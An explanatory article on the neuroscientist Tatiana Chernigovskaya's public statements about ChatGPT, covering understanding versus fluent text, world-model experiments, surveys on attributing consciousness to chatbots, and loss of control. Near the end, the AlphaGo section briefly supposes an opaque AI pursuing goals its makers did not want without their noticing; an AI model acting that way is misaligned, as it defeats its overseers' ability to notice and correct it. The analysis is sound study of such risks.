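# Tatiana Chernigovskaya on ChatGPT and large language models

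## Who Chernigovskaya is and what she has said about ChatGPT

Tatiana Chernigovskaya is a Russian neuroscientist and psycholinguist who studies how people produce, understand and learn language. She directs the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg University, and Russians outside her field know her from lectures, television and film. Since at least 2024 she has talked in public about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and its rivals. Her view, roughly, is that such programs can behave as if they understood the world without understanding it, that people could lose control of them, and that anyone who hands over their thinking to a program risks losing the ability to think. She has said this in interviews and lectures, mostly for a general audience. The sources are limited to four dated occasions, one undated conference talk, and a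 book that consists partly of older material.

### A linguist among physiologists

Chernigovskaya took her degree in English philology at St Petersburg University, specialising in experimental phonetics, the measurement of speech as sound. According to *Татьяна Владимировна Черниговская*, the university's official Russian biography of her, she then worked until 1998 at the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry, in laboratories that studied bioacoustics, differences between the two halves of the human brain, and the comparative physiology of the senses. Her 1977 thesis for the candidate's degree (the Soviet degree closest to a PhD) was in physiology, on how people hear slow rises and falls in the loudness of sounds and speech. Her 1993 thesis for the higher doctorate, on the evolution of language and cognition, counted in both linguistics and physiology.

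The university credits her with more than 360 papers and with starting Russia's first master's programmes in psycholinguistics and in cognitive studies. It also lists thirteen dissertations that she supervised, all about human language, on such subjects as hearing words in noise, reading sentences with ambiguous syntax, and the loss of verb endings in language disorders. Since 2019 she has sat on the bureau of a Russian Academy of Sciences council on the methodology of artificial intelligence and cognitive research. Her expertise is in people, so she is closer to the question of how ChatGPT affects readers and students than to the question of how the program works, on which she is an informed outsider.

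Her institute began as a laboratory and became a separate unit of St Petersburg University in 2020 on her initiative, according to the university's *圣大塔季扬娜·切尔尼戈夫斯卡娅教授荣获“奥加涅相奖”*, a Chinese-language notice of a prize she won. In the university's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2024), the English text of a long interview, she described two of the institute's methods. One is eye tracking, which follows a participant's gaze to show what they pay attention to and what they pass over. The other is encephalography, the recording of electrical activity in the brain, which researchers can run at the same time. She suggested that the two together could show, for instance, whether a person finds the "face" of an artificial intelligence interesting at all. She also said that any paper defended at the institute must report experiments and cannot be only philosophical talk.

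Her own remarks on ChatGPT would not meet that rule, since in the published texts she offers no experiment of her own on a language model. In St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2025), an interview from the following March, she listed her research topics as memory, decision-making, reading, the perception of virtual reality, the brains of simultaneous interpreters, and how readers process sentences whose syntax leaves it unclear who did what to whom. She said the brain and music had captivated her most lately. When asked about recent discoveries, she said she did not think she had made any.

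Chernigovskaya has received more recognition for popularising science than most scientists do. The Academy of Sciences gave her its 2017 gold medal for spreading scientific knowledge, and she won the 2024 Oganesson Prize, founded by the nuclear physicist Yuri Oganessian and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research. She received it for both her popular work and her research at the intersection of neurobiology, linguistics and psychology.

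### What a large language model does

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the word most likely to follow a given sequence of words. Columbia University's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* compares this to autocomplete on a phone.

Software cuts the text into short pieces, each a word or part of one. During training, the model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. After "The capital of Norway is", an untrained model assigns these probabilities more or less at random. The training procedure then compares them with the piece that actually followed, "Oslo", and slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that "Oslo" would have scored higher. It repeats this across a large part of what people have written. Nobody enters grammar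 rules or a list of capitals. The model acquires whatever grammar and geography it has because they improve its predictions.

To write, the model computes the probabilities, selects one likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A model with only this training continues documents and is not much use in conversation. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its attempts, which turns it into a program that answers questions, follows instructions and keeps up a dialogue.

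Chernigovskaya uses "GPT" (OpenAI's name for its series of models), "ChatGPT", "neural networks" and "artificial intelligence" loosely, as most people do in conversation. In the 2024 interview she called "artificial intelligence" a wrong term, saying that it properly means only a program that solves problems and that specialists had been complaining about it for twenty years to no effect. Within the same few minutes she discussed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo is not a language model and cannot hold a conversation, so readers have to check which kind of program she means in each passage.

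### The record in date order

Dates matter more for Chernigovskaya's opinions on ChatGPT than they usually do for a scholar's opinions, because a judgement she made in 2024 was about the programs of that year. In March 2025 she remarked that things which had seemed impossible six months earlier were now real.

The earliest dated source is from April 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for well over a year, so she may have talked about it before. St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya during a lecture on AI in Kazan* (2024) relays a short item by the news site Business Online about a lecture she gave with Alexander Kaplan, a neurophysiologist from Moscow. GPT comes up once, in a joke about what she would do if she were "GPT 128 C", an imaginary later version. The item is good evidence that she made the joke, but it is only a few paragraphs long, with a handful of translated quotations,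 so it is a poor source for anything she argued at length.

The interview that Olga Lipich conducted for the state news agency RIA Novosti is far more useful. The agency published it on 11 September 2024, and the university published an English version two weeks later. Chernigovskaya had just been at a conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, and Lipich asked about that and many other subjects, including foie gras, gene editing, the origin of conscience, and why teenagers leave out commas. Two passages concern language models, one about people who believe that such programs are conscious and one about students who hand in papers the programs wrote. The text includes the questions, so readers can see what prompted each remark. This matters because Lipich often supplied the opinion herself. For example, she suggested in a question that intelligence was declining, especially among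 the young, now that information comes so easily. Chernigovskaya replied only that everything has its effect and went on to student papers, so it would be wrong to quote her as having announced a decline.

The exact English wording is also too unreliable to support close interpretation. In it, Lipich asks about "GPT chat rooms", which is probably a mistake for ChatGPT. Chernigovskaya was also speaking rather than writing. After defining consciousness, she immediately added that she could not promise the same answer the day after tomorrow.

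The university published its own interview with her on 19 March 2025 to mark the Oganesson Prize. She mentions ChatGPT by name, as well as DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that a colleague had used to produce a long account of her career. The interview again appears as full questions and answers, and most of it is about AI, so it may be the best single source for her general attitude. But her employer's press office was congratulating her on an award and did not press her on evidence. For example, she says she has read several articles in reputable international journals on how relying on AI affects creative ability, but she does not name them and is not asked to.

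St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya*, an undated English version of another RIA Novosti report, covers her talk at a conference called "Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness" at the Academy of Sciences. The agency quotes her at some length on what artificial systems still lack, with large language models as one example among several. She mentions that many survey respondents now attribute a degree of consciousness to chatbots. She discussed a similar survey after Kathmandu, so the talk is probably later than the 2024 conference, but that is a guess, and the talk is not evidence of whether her views changed from year to year.

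Chernigovskaya's most recent statement, and her fullest on the distinction between thinking and understanding, is a lecture from August 2026. It is also the least well documented. She gave the lecture, titled "Cognition: Who or What?", on the first day of the 11th International Conference on Cognitive Science, which ran in Nizhny Novgorod from 24 to 28 August. NIA Nizhny Novgorod's *Международная конференция по когнитивной науке стартовала в Нижнем Новгороде* (2026) quotes the regional science minister, who presented the event as a meeting of psychology, linguistics, neurobiology and programming. Inna Koroleva, a reporter for the same news agency, attended the lecture and summarised what she took to be its main points in NIA Nizhny Novgorod's *«Нам бы надо опомниться»* (2026) ("We ought to come to our senses"). Twenty-one minutes later the agency published a shorter piece on the AI passage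 alone, NIA Nizhny Novgorod's *Татьяна Черниговская* (2026).

The two reports came from the same agency on the same morning and share several quotations, so they count as one source. The agency quotes Chernigovskaya directly on understanding and memory, but it paraphrases her most important claim about language models, which is that they have no real picture of the world. The shorter report does not mention ChatGPT by name either. It refers to artificial intelligence that learns from human texts, which is a fair description of a language model. In a small sign of haste, Koroleva calls Chernigovskaya the head of a laboratory, but the laboratory had become an institute in 2020, so the title was six years out of date unless her post has changed. The agency has "independent" in its full name although a regional government body founded it, but this hardly matters for coverage of a lecture about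 ants, octopuses and the multiplication table.

The same summer, she and the neurophysiologist Konstantin Anokhin published a book, *Мозг и его «Я»* ("The Brain and Its Self"). The Moscow publisher AST dates it 2026, but much of its material is older. Svetlana Yastrebova's review *What is my mind?* (2026), in Troitsky Variant — Nauka, a newspaper published by scientists and science journalists, describes three parts. The first is a short history of brain research. The second, the "Altai Dialogues", consists of conversations recorded in the Altai several years ago, in which Chernigovskaya and Anokhin draw up twenty questions that a theory of the brain must answer and end by equating brain and mind. The third reprints television appearances, conference talks and articles. Some of this material may be older than ChatGPT, so a passage from the book can count as her opinion of present-day systems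 only if its original date is known. For most purposes, the interviews are safer sources.

On 26 September 2026, a month after the Nizhny Novgorod lecture, the National Centre "Russia" held a public lecture event on the limits of the human, with more than 700 guests. Chernigovskaya would be expected at such an event, but whether she took part is unconfirmed. *В НЦ «Россия» прошёл Открытый лекторий «Создавая будущее»* (2026), from RT's Russian service, names three speakers, from the United States, Malaysia and Chile, and does not mention her.

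### Sayings without a source

Far more people have probably encountered Chernigovskaya through quotations than through any of these texts. Russian sites circulate her aphorisms on the brain, upbringing and whom to avoid. One example is RuNews24's *«Не общайтесь с придурками»* (2026), roughly "Don't associate with idiots", which introduces her as a scholar whose phrases go viral and immediately circulate as quotations.

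Such sayings are poor evidence, even where she did say something similar. They seldom come with a date or an occasion, so nobody can check the wording against a recording or find out what the question was. Dates matter especially for remarks about AI, because the technology has changed. An undated saying about "monsters", for example, could come from either of two occasions on which she meant different programs. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, she told a conference on education that "digital monsters" surround us and are multiplying, as St Petersburg University's *‘Preserving humanity in a digital world’* reports. Her examples were programs that win at chess, Go and shogi. In the RIA Novosti interview three years later, she used "electronic monsters" to mean networks that write novels and make films.

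## Whether fluent text shows understanding

In her August 2026 lecture, Chernigovskaya argued that fluent text does not show understanding. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she began by separating thinking from understanding, and cited the philosopher David Chalmers. She said that understanding is compression, meaning the ability to say what a text is ultimately about. She distinguished this from having a large memory, and said she knows several people with perfect recall who "know everything" but are very bad at working things out. In her view, artificial intelligence learns from human texts but has no real picture of the world, although good training lets it behave as if it had one. The lack becomes visible when the program has to carry knowledge from one field into another or match it to the physical world. This last point is the most useful because it identifies abilities that experimenters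 can test.

She does not seem to rule out machine minds on principle. According to the agency's longer report, the lecture raised the questions of whether cognition needs a biological basis and whether it could arise without one, and her answer was "most likely, yes". That answer is ambiguous, but she went on to say that there are different kinds of life and that people should be more modest about recognising it on other planets, so she probably meant that cognition could arise without biology.

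### Whose definition it is

Neither report makes clear whether "understanding is compression" is Chalmers's definition or Chernigovskaya's own. Chalmers does not define understanding that way in his main paper on the subject, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the text of an address he gave in January 2023. There he takes judging, such as judging that the sky is blue, as the model case of thinking. Towards the end he extends his conclusions to understanding, which he does not sharply distinguish from thinking.

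Chalmers's address concerns a common objection to language models, that words mean nothing to a system that has never seen or touched anything. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses. He argues that it could still do arithmetic, reason that it exists because it thinks, and form hypotheses about what causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp the concept "red" or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also read and write, it could think about Barack Obama or water, because the words it received would trace back, through other people, to Obama himself and to actual water. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses limits what a language model could understand but does not show that it understands nothing. He leaves other objections open and does not claim that the models of the time understood.

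Chernigovskaya may have been thinking of another occasion, such as Chalmers's June 2024 talk *Stochastic Parrots or Emergent Reasoners*, on whether language models can understand. The idea of compression has a clearer source in the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who in 2002 defended the thesis that "comprehension is compression", meaning that to comprehend something is to explain many facts from few assumptions. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld developed a version for everyday understanding, in which a person holds a compact core of information and can generate from it whatever they need to know about the subject.

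Chalmers is an awkward authority for her conclusion. In the slides for his address, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), he argued that a program which truly minimised its errors in predicting text would plausibly need deep models of the world, and with them genuine thought and understanding. He allowed that this argument could fail if no neural network can think, if some unthinking method predicts text just as well, or if training cannot find the right program. He also listed faults in the models of early 2023, including bad glitches in reasoning and the lack of genuine memory, and expected developers to overcome many of them within a decade or two. The technology site The Decoder reports that he has since described AI systems as having world models, which he likens to beliefs. In the abstract of a talk from May 2026, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he called the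 models at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs".

### Prediction and compression

Every language model can serve as a compressor in the precise sense engineers use. Suppose a sender and a receiver run identical copies of a model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. Before each word, both copies compute the same probabilities for what comes next, so the sender can use short codes for likely words and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code for a word with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long. A word with probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit, a word with probability 1/4 takes 2, and a word with probability 1/1000 takes about 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Together, those three words take about 13 bits, compared with about 47 for picking three words from a list of 50,000 without a model.

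Every improvement in prediction therefore lowers the average cost per word, so predicting text better and compressing it further are mathematically the same task. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind explored this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Their model Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, yet it shrank fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. (These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which is enormous.)

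Chernigovskaya takes understanding to mean grasping the gist. If it meant compression in the engineer's sense, she would have lost the argument. A compressed file must preserve every comma, while a gist leaves out almost everything. Predictable words take up very few bits in a compressed file. Most of the bits go to unexpected names, odd adjectives and typing errors, which are the first things a summary omits. Chinchilla, for example, compressed images efficiently without being able to describe what any of them showed.

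Knowing what a text is about still helps in predicting it. A model that has identified a letter as a polite refusal can give "unfortunately" a far higher probability than it otherwise would. Mathematicians make this exact by dividing the description of some data into one part for its regularities and another for the remaining noise. The Kolmogorov structure function helps them find the boundary between the two. Gist, in Chernigovskaya's sense, would belong to the first part. Training for good prediction favours models that capture such structure, but it does not guarantee that they capture all of it or can state it separately.

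Chatbots now do well on Chernigovskaya's own test. When asked what a long document is about, they usually give a serviceable answer. A sceptic who denies that they understand therefore needs a criterion beyond getting the gist, and for Chernigovskaya that is the picture of the world.

### Language and thought

Good prose is weak evidence of such a picture, because mastery of a language is partly separate from the abilities people use it for. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) distinguished formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language well enough to produce correct sentences. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people mean. They judged that the models of the time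 had become very good at the first but remained patchy at the second. The judgement on functional competence is now out of date, but the distinction still explains why a reader can easily overrate a well-written answer, since the two abilities usually come together in people.

Language and reasoning can be separate in people too. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in *Логическое мышление не зависит от языка* ("Logical thinking does not depend on language"), a news report for the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes experiments by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with people who had lost the ability to understand and produce speech after a stroke. The participants did as well as healthy people on puzzles without words, such as finding the hidden rule that turned one number into another or completing a geometric pattern. They used gestures and drawings to explain the rules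 they had found. Brain scans of healthy volunteers also showed that the language areas were not active while they solved logical problems.

This supports Chernigovskaya's conclusion about language models better than it supports her premises. Earlier in the lecture, according to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she said that language determines a person's picture of the world, and quoted the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky as saying that thought takes form in words. If she were entirely right, a program that had processed a large part of what people have written should have acquired much of their picture of the world too.

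Her remark about small children supports her case better. She said that children of two or three can navigate meanings long before they can handle syntax. A model that learns only from text starts instead with words, and can learn what they refer to only from how people combine them.

### Whether models build a picture of the world

Chalmers's slides give a good example of how a model might form a picture of the world from text alone. He argued that a sophisticated model trained on a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall, would naturally arrive at hypotheses about how the stations connect. A map is also far shorter than a list of every possible journey, so in this case prediction, compression and understanding would coincide.

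Researchers have tested the idea on small models whose training they controlled. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. A second program could still work out the state of each square from the model's internal numbers, with an error below 2%. When the researchers altered those numbers to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to match. The numbers formed a world model in the machine-learning sense, which is an internal representation that matches the structure of some part of the world and that the program uses.

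Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), where they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The models produced valid routes almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some passing over others. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to about two thirds. This is very close to Chernigovskaya's description of a system that behaves as if it had a picture until something disturbs the routine.

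Vafa and colleagues came even closer to her point about transferring knowledge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the next position very accurately. They then adapted it to the related task of predicting the force on a planet. If the model had worked out Newton's law of gravity, it should have needed little help. Instead, the formulas that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

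These experiments show that a model can predict accurately with a sound internal picture of its subject, as in Othello, or with a poor one. They do not show which a commercial chatbot has on a given subject, because chatbots are far larger and their training text includes Newton's law itself and centuries of explanation. "No real picture of the world" is therefore too sweeping. The evidence fits better with many partial pictures of uneven quality, and nobody can tell from an answer's fluency how good the underlying picture is.

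Chernigovskaya might also object to the method. In *More on Brain and Semiosis* (2021), written before ChatGPT existed, she wrote that experimental neuroscientists presume that knowing the properties of neurons and their connections automatically brings understanding. The same doubt applies to a program's internal numbers. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside their model and showed that it affected the moves, which is more than most brain studies can do. Whether the model therefore understands the game depends on what one means by understanding.

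### Easy questions about visible things

Her claim about the physical world is easier to test on current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google in November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably 18 models answer questions that most people find simple. They started with embarrassing model errors that people had posted on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

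The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Occasional slips could account for most of this drop, since a system that errs at random 4% of the time will get four out of four attempts right only 85% of the time (0.96⁴). The selection of questions also lowers the scores, because each family of variants grew from a question that at least one of five test models had got wrong in four attempts. The least consistent of the 18 models had a much larger gap, with at least one success in 80 percentage points more families than it answered consistently.

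Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these than with questions about text and symbols. Models also failed consistently on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that range from reading words in an image to following moving objects. It uses tasks that ordinary people solve reliably and that nobody can answer from general knowledge.

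So Chernigovskaya was right that models have trouble matching what they know to the physical world, at least when they have to look at it. They may still have some picture of the world. A person with very poor eyesight would also miscount the mugs but would still know what steam is and why it rises. Questions about how objects behave would test her claim better, but the exam has only 16 on common sense and physical reasoning and 8 on cause and effect. A planned category for analogies, the closest thing to carrying an idea from one field to another, ended up with no questions.

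### Memory and the mathematics of 2026

The comparison with people who remember everything has held up worst. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast behind it with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of the questions right. The other uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, and gets only 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. Anyone who equates understanding with performance has to prefer the table, but the formula captures how distance depends on time, so people who care about what is inside the program will prefer it. Chernigovskaya's acquaintances with perfect memories resemble the program that uses the table.

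A table can return only what someone put into it, but in 2026 AI systems produced proofs that nobody had written before. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down and give infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right about the method, the agents had to construct the proof. Kelly and colleagues mention it together with Alpöge's formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. That formalisation is in Lean 4, a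 language that lets a computer check every step.

Chernigovskaya compared these systems to acquaintances of hers who, she complained, cannot work things out. Proving a theorem requires working something out, so the comparison fails on the point she was making. It may still fit a chatbot that repeats a partly memorized fact, but it does not describe what these systems can do at their best.

She could reply by returning to her first distinction, that solving problems is thinking and understanding is something more. Mathematicians know the difference well, since one can check every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. On her definition, the test for a system that has proved something would be whether it can also explain what the proof is about and what makes it work. Chen and colleagues cite a related idea from the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to the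 ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For instance, an examiner could drop one of the theorem's assumptions and ask which steps of the proof still hold. People can put such questions to a model and mark the answers, so her claim would still be testable.

It also commits her to saying that the programs think, which some philosophers would not accept. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, moving from one idea to the next without being guided by reasons. Long proofs are hard to explain by association alone, although a checker that rejects every faulty step could perhaps turn loose associations into a sound argument.

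Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) describes an imaginary chatbot that does better than people at every task but supposedly experiences nothing, and asks whether it understands. Readers who say no are making consciousness a condition of understanding, so no test score could change their minds. Chernigovskaya's definition in the lecture does not mention experience and requires only the ability to say what a text is about, which a program can get right or wrong.

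## Trust, belief in machine consciousness and loss of control

At the 2024 conference in Kathmandu, Chernigovskaya heard Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, speak about people who attribute consciousness to AI. In the RIA Novosti interview afterwards, Olga Lipich told her that 67% of Colombatto's American respondents had said AI was conscious. Lipich took the opposite view and asked whether Chernigovskaya did too. "Likewise," she replied. "But this is America."

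She gave no reason for disagreeing and was more interested in repeating the survey. She suggested asking people in Russia, Nepal, India, Japan and China, including Chinese rice farmers who had never used GPT, and comparing mathematicians with historians or journalists. She also wanted researchers to ask the same people again after a year or two, because she was sure the numbers would change.

### What the 67% means

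Lipich cited a real figure but misstated what it means. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants read a short description of ChatGPT and answered on a scale from 1 (it clearly had no conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly had them). A third of them chose 1, and the 67% is everyone who chose 2 or higher.

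*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) later reported an average answer of 25.56, which rules out Lipich's version. If half the participants had chosen 51 and the other half 1, the average would have been 26, so fewer than half can have chosen an answer in the upper part of the scale, which leans towards consciousness.

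Lipich's mistake is understandable because Colombatto encouraged it. In the University of Waterloo press release *Is AI conscious?* (2024), she said that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". The philosophical paper *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) also cites the survey as showing that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious.

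A direct question produces a much lower number. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked a nationally representative sample between 2021 and 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient. About a fifth said yes, according to the website BroBible, which cited New Scientist. Someone who faintly suspects that an AI is sentient can choose 5 on a scale of 100 but will probably not answer yes.

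Colombatto and Fleming collected their answers in July 2023. When Colombatto and colleagues put the same question to 410 Americans a year later, 43% chose 1, half chose 6 or lower, and the average fell to 21.51. Belief in ChatGPT's consciousness had, if anything, fallen slightly while the programs improved. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the drop reflects differences between the two samples, since other evidence suggests that using ChatGPT makes people more inclined to see a mind in it. Chernigovskaya had proposed following the same people over time, which neither survey did.

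*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) is close to the cross-cultural study she proposed. It covered ten countries, including India and Japan from her list but not Russia, Nepal or China. Three quarters of users rated the chatbot "conscious", though this may include people who answered "somewhat". Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found it more humanlike on average than those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.98 against 3.29), although individuals within each group differed by more than that. She was right that one country could not represent the rest. But if she meant by "this is America" that people elsewhere would be more sceptical, the study found the opposite.

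The way a chatbot talks also affects survey answers. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which chatbots seemed conscious mainly because they reflected on their own thinking and expressed emotion, and less because they seemed knowledgeable. Developers can adjust how much a chatbot reflects on itself or expresses emotion, so results could change between surveys even if people's general beliefs about machines stayed the same.

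### Who takes a chatbot's advice

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who think a chatbot is conscious trust it more. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. Participants still changed their answer in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted it, and were no more accurate than before.

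Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The data were about 50 times more probable if there was no link than if there was a positive one. These participants said they trusted ChatGPT more in general, so what people say about trust can differ from what they do. People who rated the program as more intelligent, meaning more able to reason, remember and plan, were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings such as happiness or fear were slightly less likely to do so.

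So the belief that troubled Lipich may mislead people less than the ordinary and often correct belief that the program is clever. But guessing populations is a narrow test, and Colombatto and colleagues point out that apparent emotion could matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship or their mental health.

### "Just a programme"

Chernigovskaya's own view of machine consciousness has to be inferred from several remarks. In the 2024 interview she called artificial intelligence "just a programme that can solve problems, and nothing else". She immediately added that she and Lipich were discussing something else, because otherwise nobody would ask whether it had consciousness. Earlier in the interview she had said that people need to understand consciousness partly to protect themselves from something similar that may develop in artificial intelligence.

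These statements are consistent if the first is about the term "artificial intelligence", which in her strict sense means a tool for solving problems. The systems now called by that name may become more than a tool, and people would need to know what consciousness is to notice. Her Academy of Sciences talk supports this reading. She said there that the gap in meaning between artificial and natural intelligence has not yet been bridged, "but the key word is 'yet'". Quoting only "just a programme" therefore makes her sound far more dismissive than she is.

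She thinks the systems are already "something else" because people ask whether they are conscious. This is a weak reason, because such questions mainly reflect something about the people who ask them. In 2022 a Google engineer declared LaMDA, the company's conversational system, sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*.

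Calling the system "just a programme" would not settle the question either. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, says such arguments are often too quick. It draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the task a system performs, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. An accurate account at one level does not make the others false. For example, describing a brain as cells exchanging signals does not rule out that the person is thinking.

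The bigger difficulty is that she uses two definitions of consciousness. She told Lipich that it was the ability to reason, draw conclusions, evaluate oneself, try to understand what another person is thinking, and act accordingly. Chatbots now do much of this, at least outwardly, so by that definition the respondents who leaned towards thinking them conscious would have some grounds for their view. At the Academy she equated consciousness with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it. Colombatto and Fleming asked about something close to this, and only this second definition gives her much reason to disagree with those respondents.

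Most experts share Chernigovskaya's view on qualia, at least for present systems. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* reports wide agreement that current chatbots are not conscious, but also a view that the evidence is inconclusive. In his book *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that neither experts nor society know whether AI will be conscious, and that society will not find out.

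That would be awkward for Chernigovskaya, because her main moral warning depends on people recognising when a machine becomes conscious. She doesn't object to AI as a tool. But if people create "progeny" for themselves, she said at the Academy, they will face an unimaginably large moral crisis as soon as it acquires qualia. Her co-author Konstantin Anokhin, who spoke at the same conference, told RIA Novosti that artificial consciousness may be possible but that nobody should try to build it. He wants developers to keep to systems that are "cognitively unconscious", which they could do only if they could tell whether a system was conscious.

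### Whether an AI needs a body

In the interview, Chernigovskaya only raised the question of a body, and her examples were about what people would tolerate at home. She would accept a humanoid, but not an iron cockroach the size of a dog, even a useful one she could switch off, or an artificial octopus that lived in her bathroom and did the laundry.

Her remark at the Academy was about the machines themselves. Cognition involves the body as well as the brain, she said, and artificial intelligence does not yet have a body. She listed this with other things that artificial systems lack, including common sense, the ability to reproduce and a society of their own, since they do not communicate with one another "beyond our will". (Developers now run AI agents in large teams, so a good deal hangs on those last three words.)

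None of this implies that a mind must have a body. Chernigovskaya said in 2026 that cognition could probably arise without biology, which suggests that an artificial body might be enough. Chalmers uses an imaginary being without senses to argue that some thinking needs no body at all.

People certainly attribute minds to programs that have none. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 paper on why they do so, cites experiments in which the impression of a mind persisted even after participants learned that the system was artificial. Chernigovskaya may be too confident that people will welcome humanoid robots. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* discusses research that traced the unease humanlike robots can cause to something other than appearance itself. It notes that people expect machines to plan and calculate but regard feeling as a human trait, so a robot that seemed to have feelings might bother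 them whatever its shape.

### AlphaGo's move

Chernigovskaya fears losing control of programs whose behavior their makers no longer understand. Her example is AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which she called a "wake-up call". She said that the program played a beautiful move nobody had made before, and that experts could not understand where it came from. Some described its logic as "alien".

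The move, the 37th of the second game, did astonish professional players, and some at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on human games and then on games against itself. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play there about once in 10,000 times, but its calculations favoured the move as a way to win. DeepMind therefore knew the program's goal and how it chose moves, but could not give the sort of reason a Go teacher would give a pupil.

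Chernigovskaya wondered whether such programs still follow "the Aristotelian logic that we have built in". But nobody builds such a logic into a neural network, which gets its abilities from training. Its makers therefore have difficulty understanding it from the start, whether or not it ever surpasses them.

AlphaGo is also a poor example of lost control, because it surprised everyone while doing exactly what DeepMind wanted, which was to win at Go. An opaque program becomes dangerous when it pursues something its makers did not want and they fail to notice, whether or not it is conscious. Chernigovskaya tends to discuss consciousness and control together, but a machine that had feelings and still did what it was told would mainly raise the question of how people should treat it.

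### Fakes and children

Her concerns about the internet are more practical. She told Lipich that technology can now fake anything, and that a child might see their own parents walking and talking online when none of it was real. Such a child risks "disappearing physically", by which she presumably meant that someone could lure them away. She also warned that an online friend who claims to be 12 might be 72 and the leader of a drug gang.

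Chernigovskaya thinks banning the internet is useless. She would instead limit how much time children spend on it and what they see there. She would also have parents and teachers explain the danger and tell children which sites are reliable. She compared the web to a rubbish dump, where a child who goes to play may end up in hospital.

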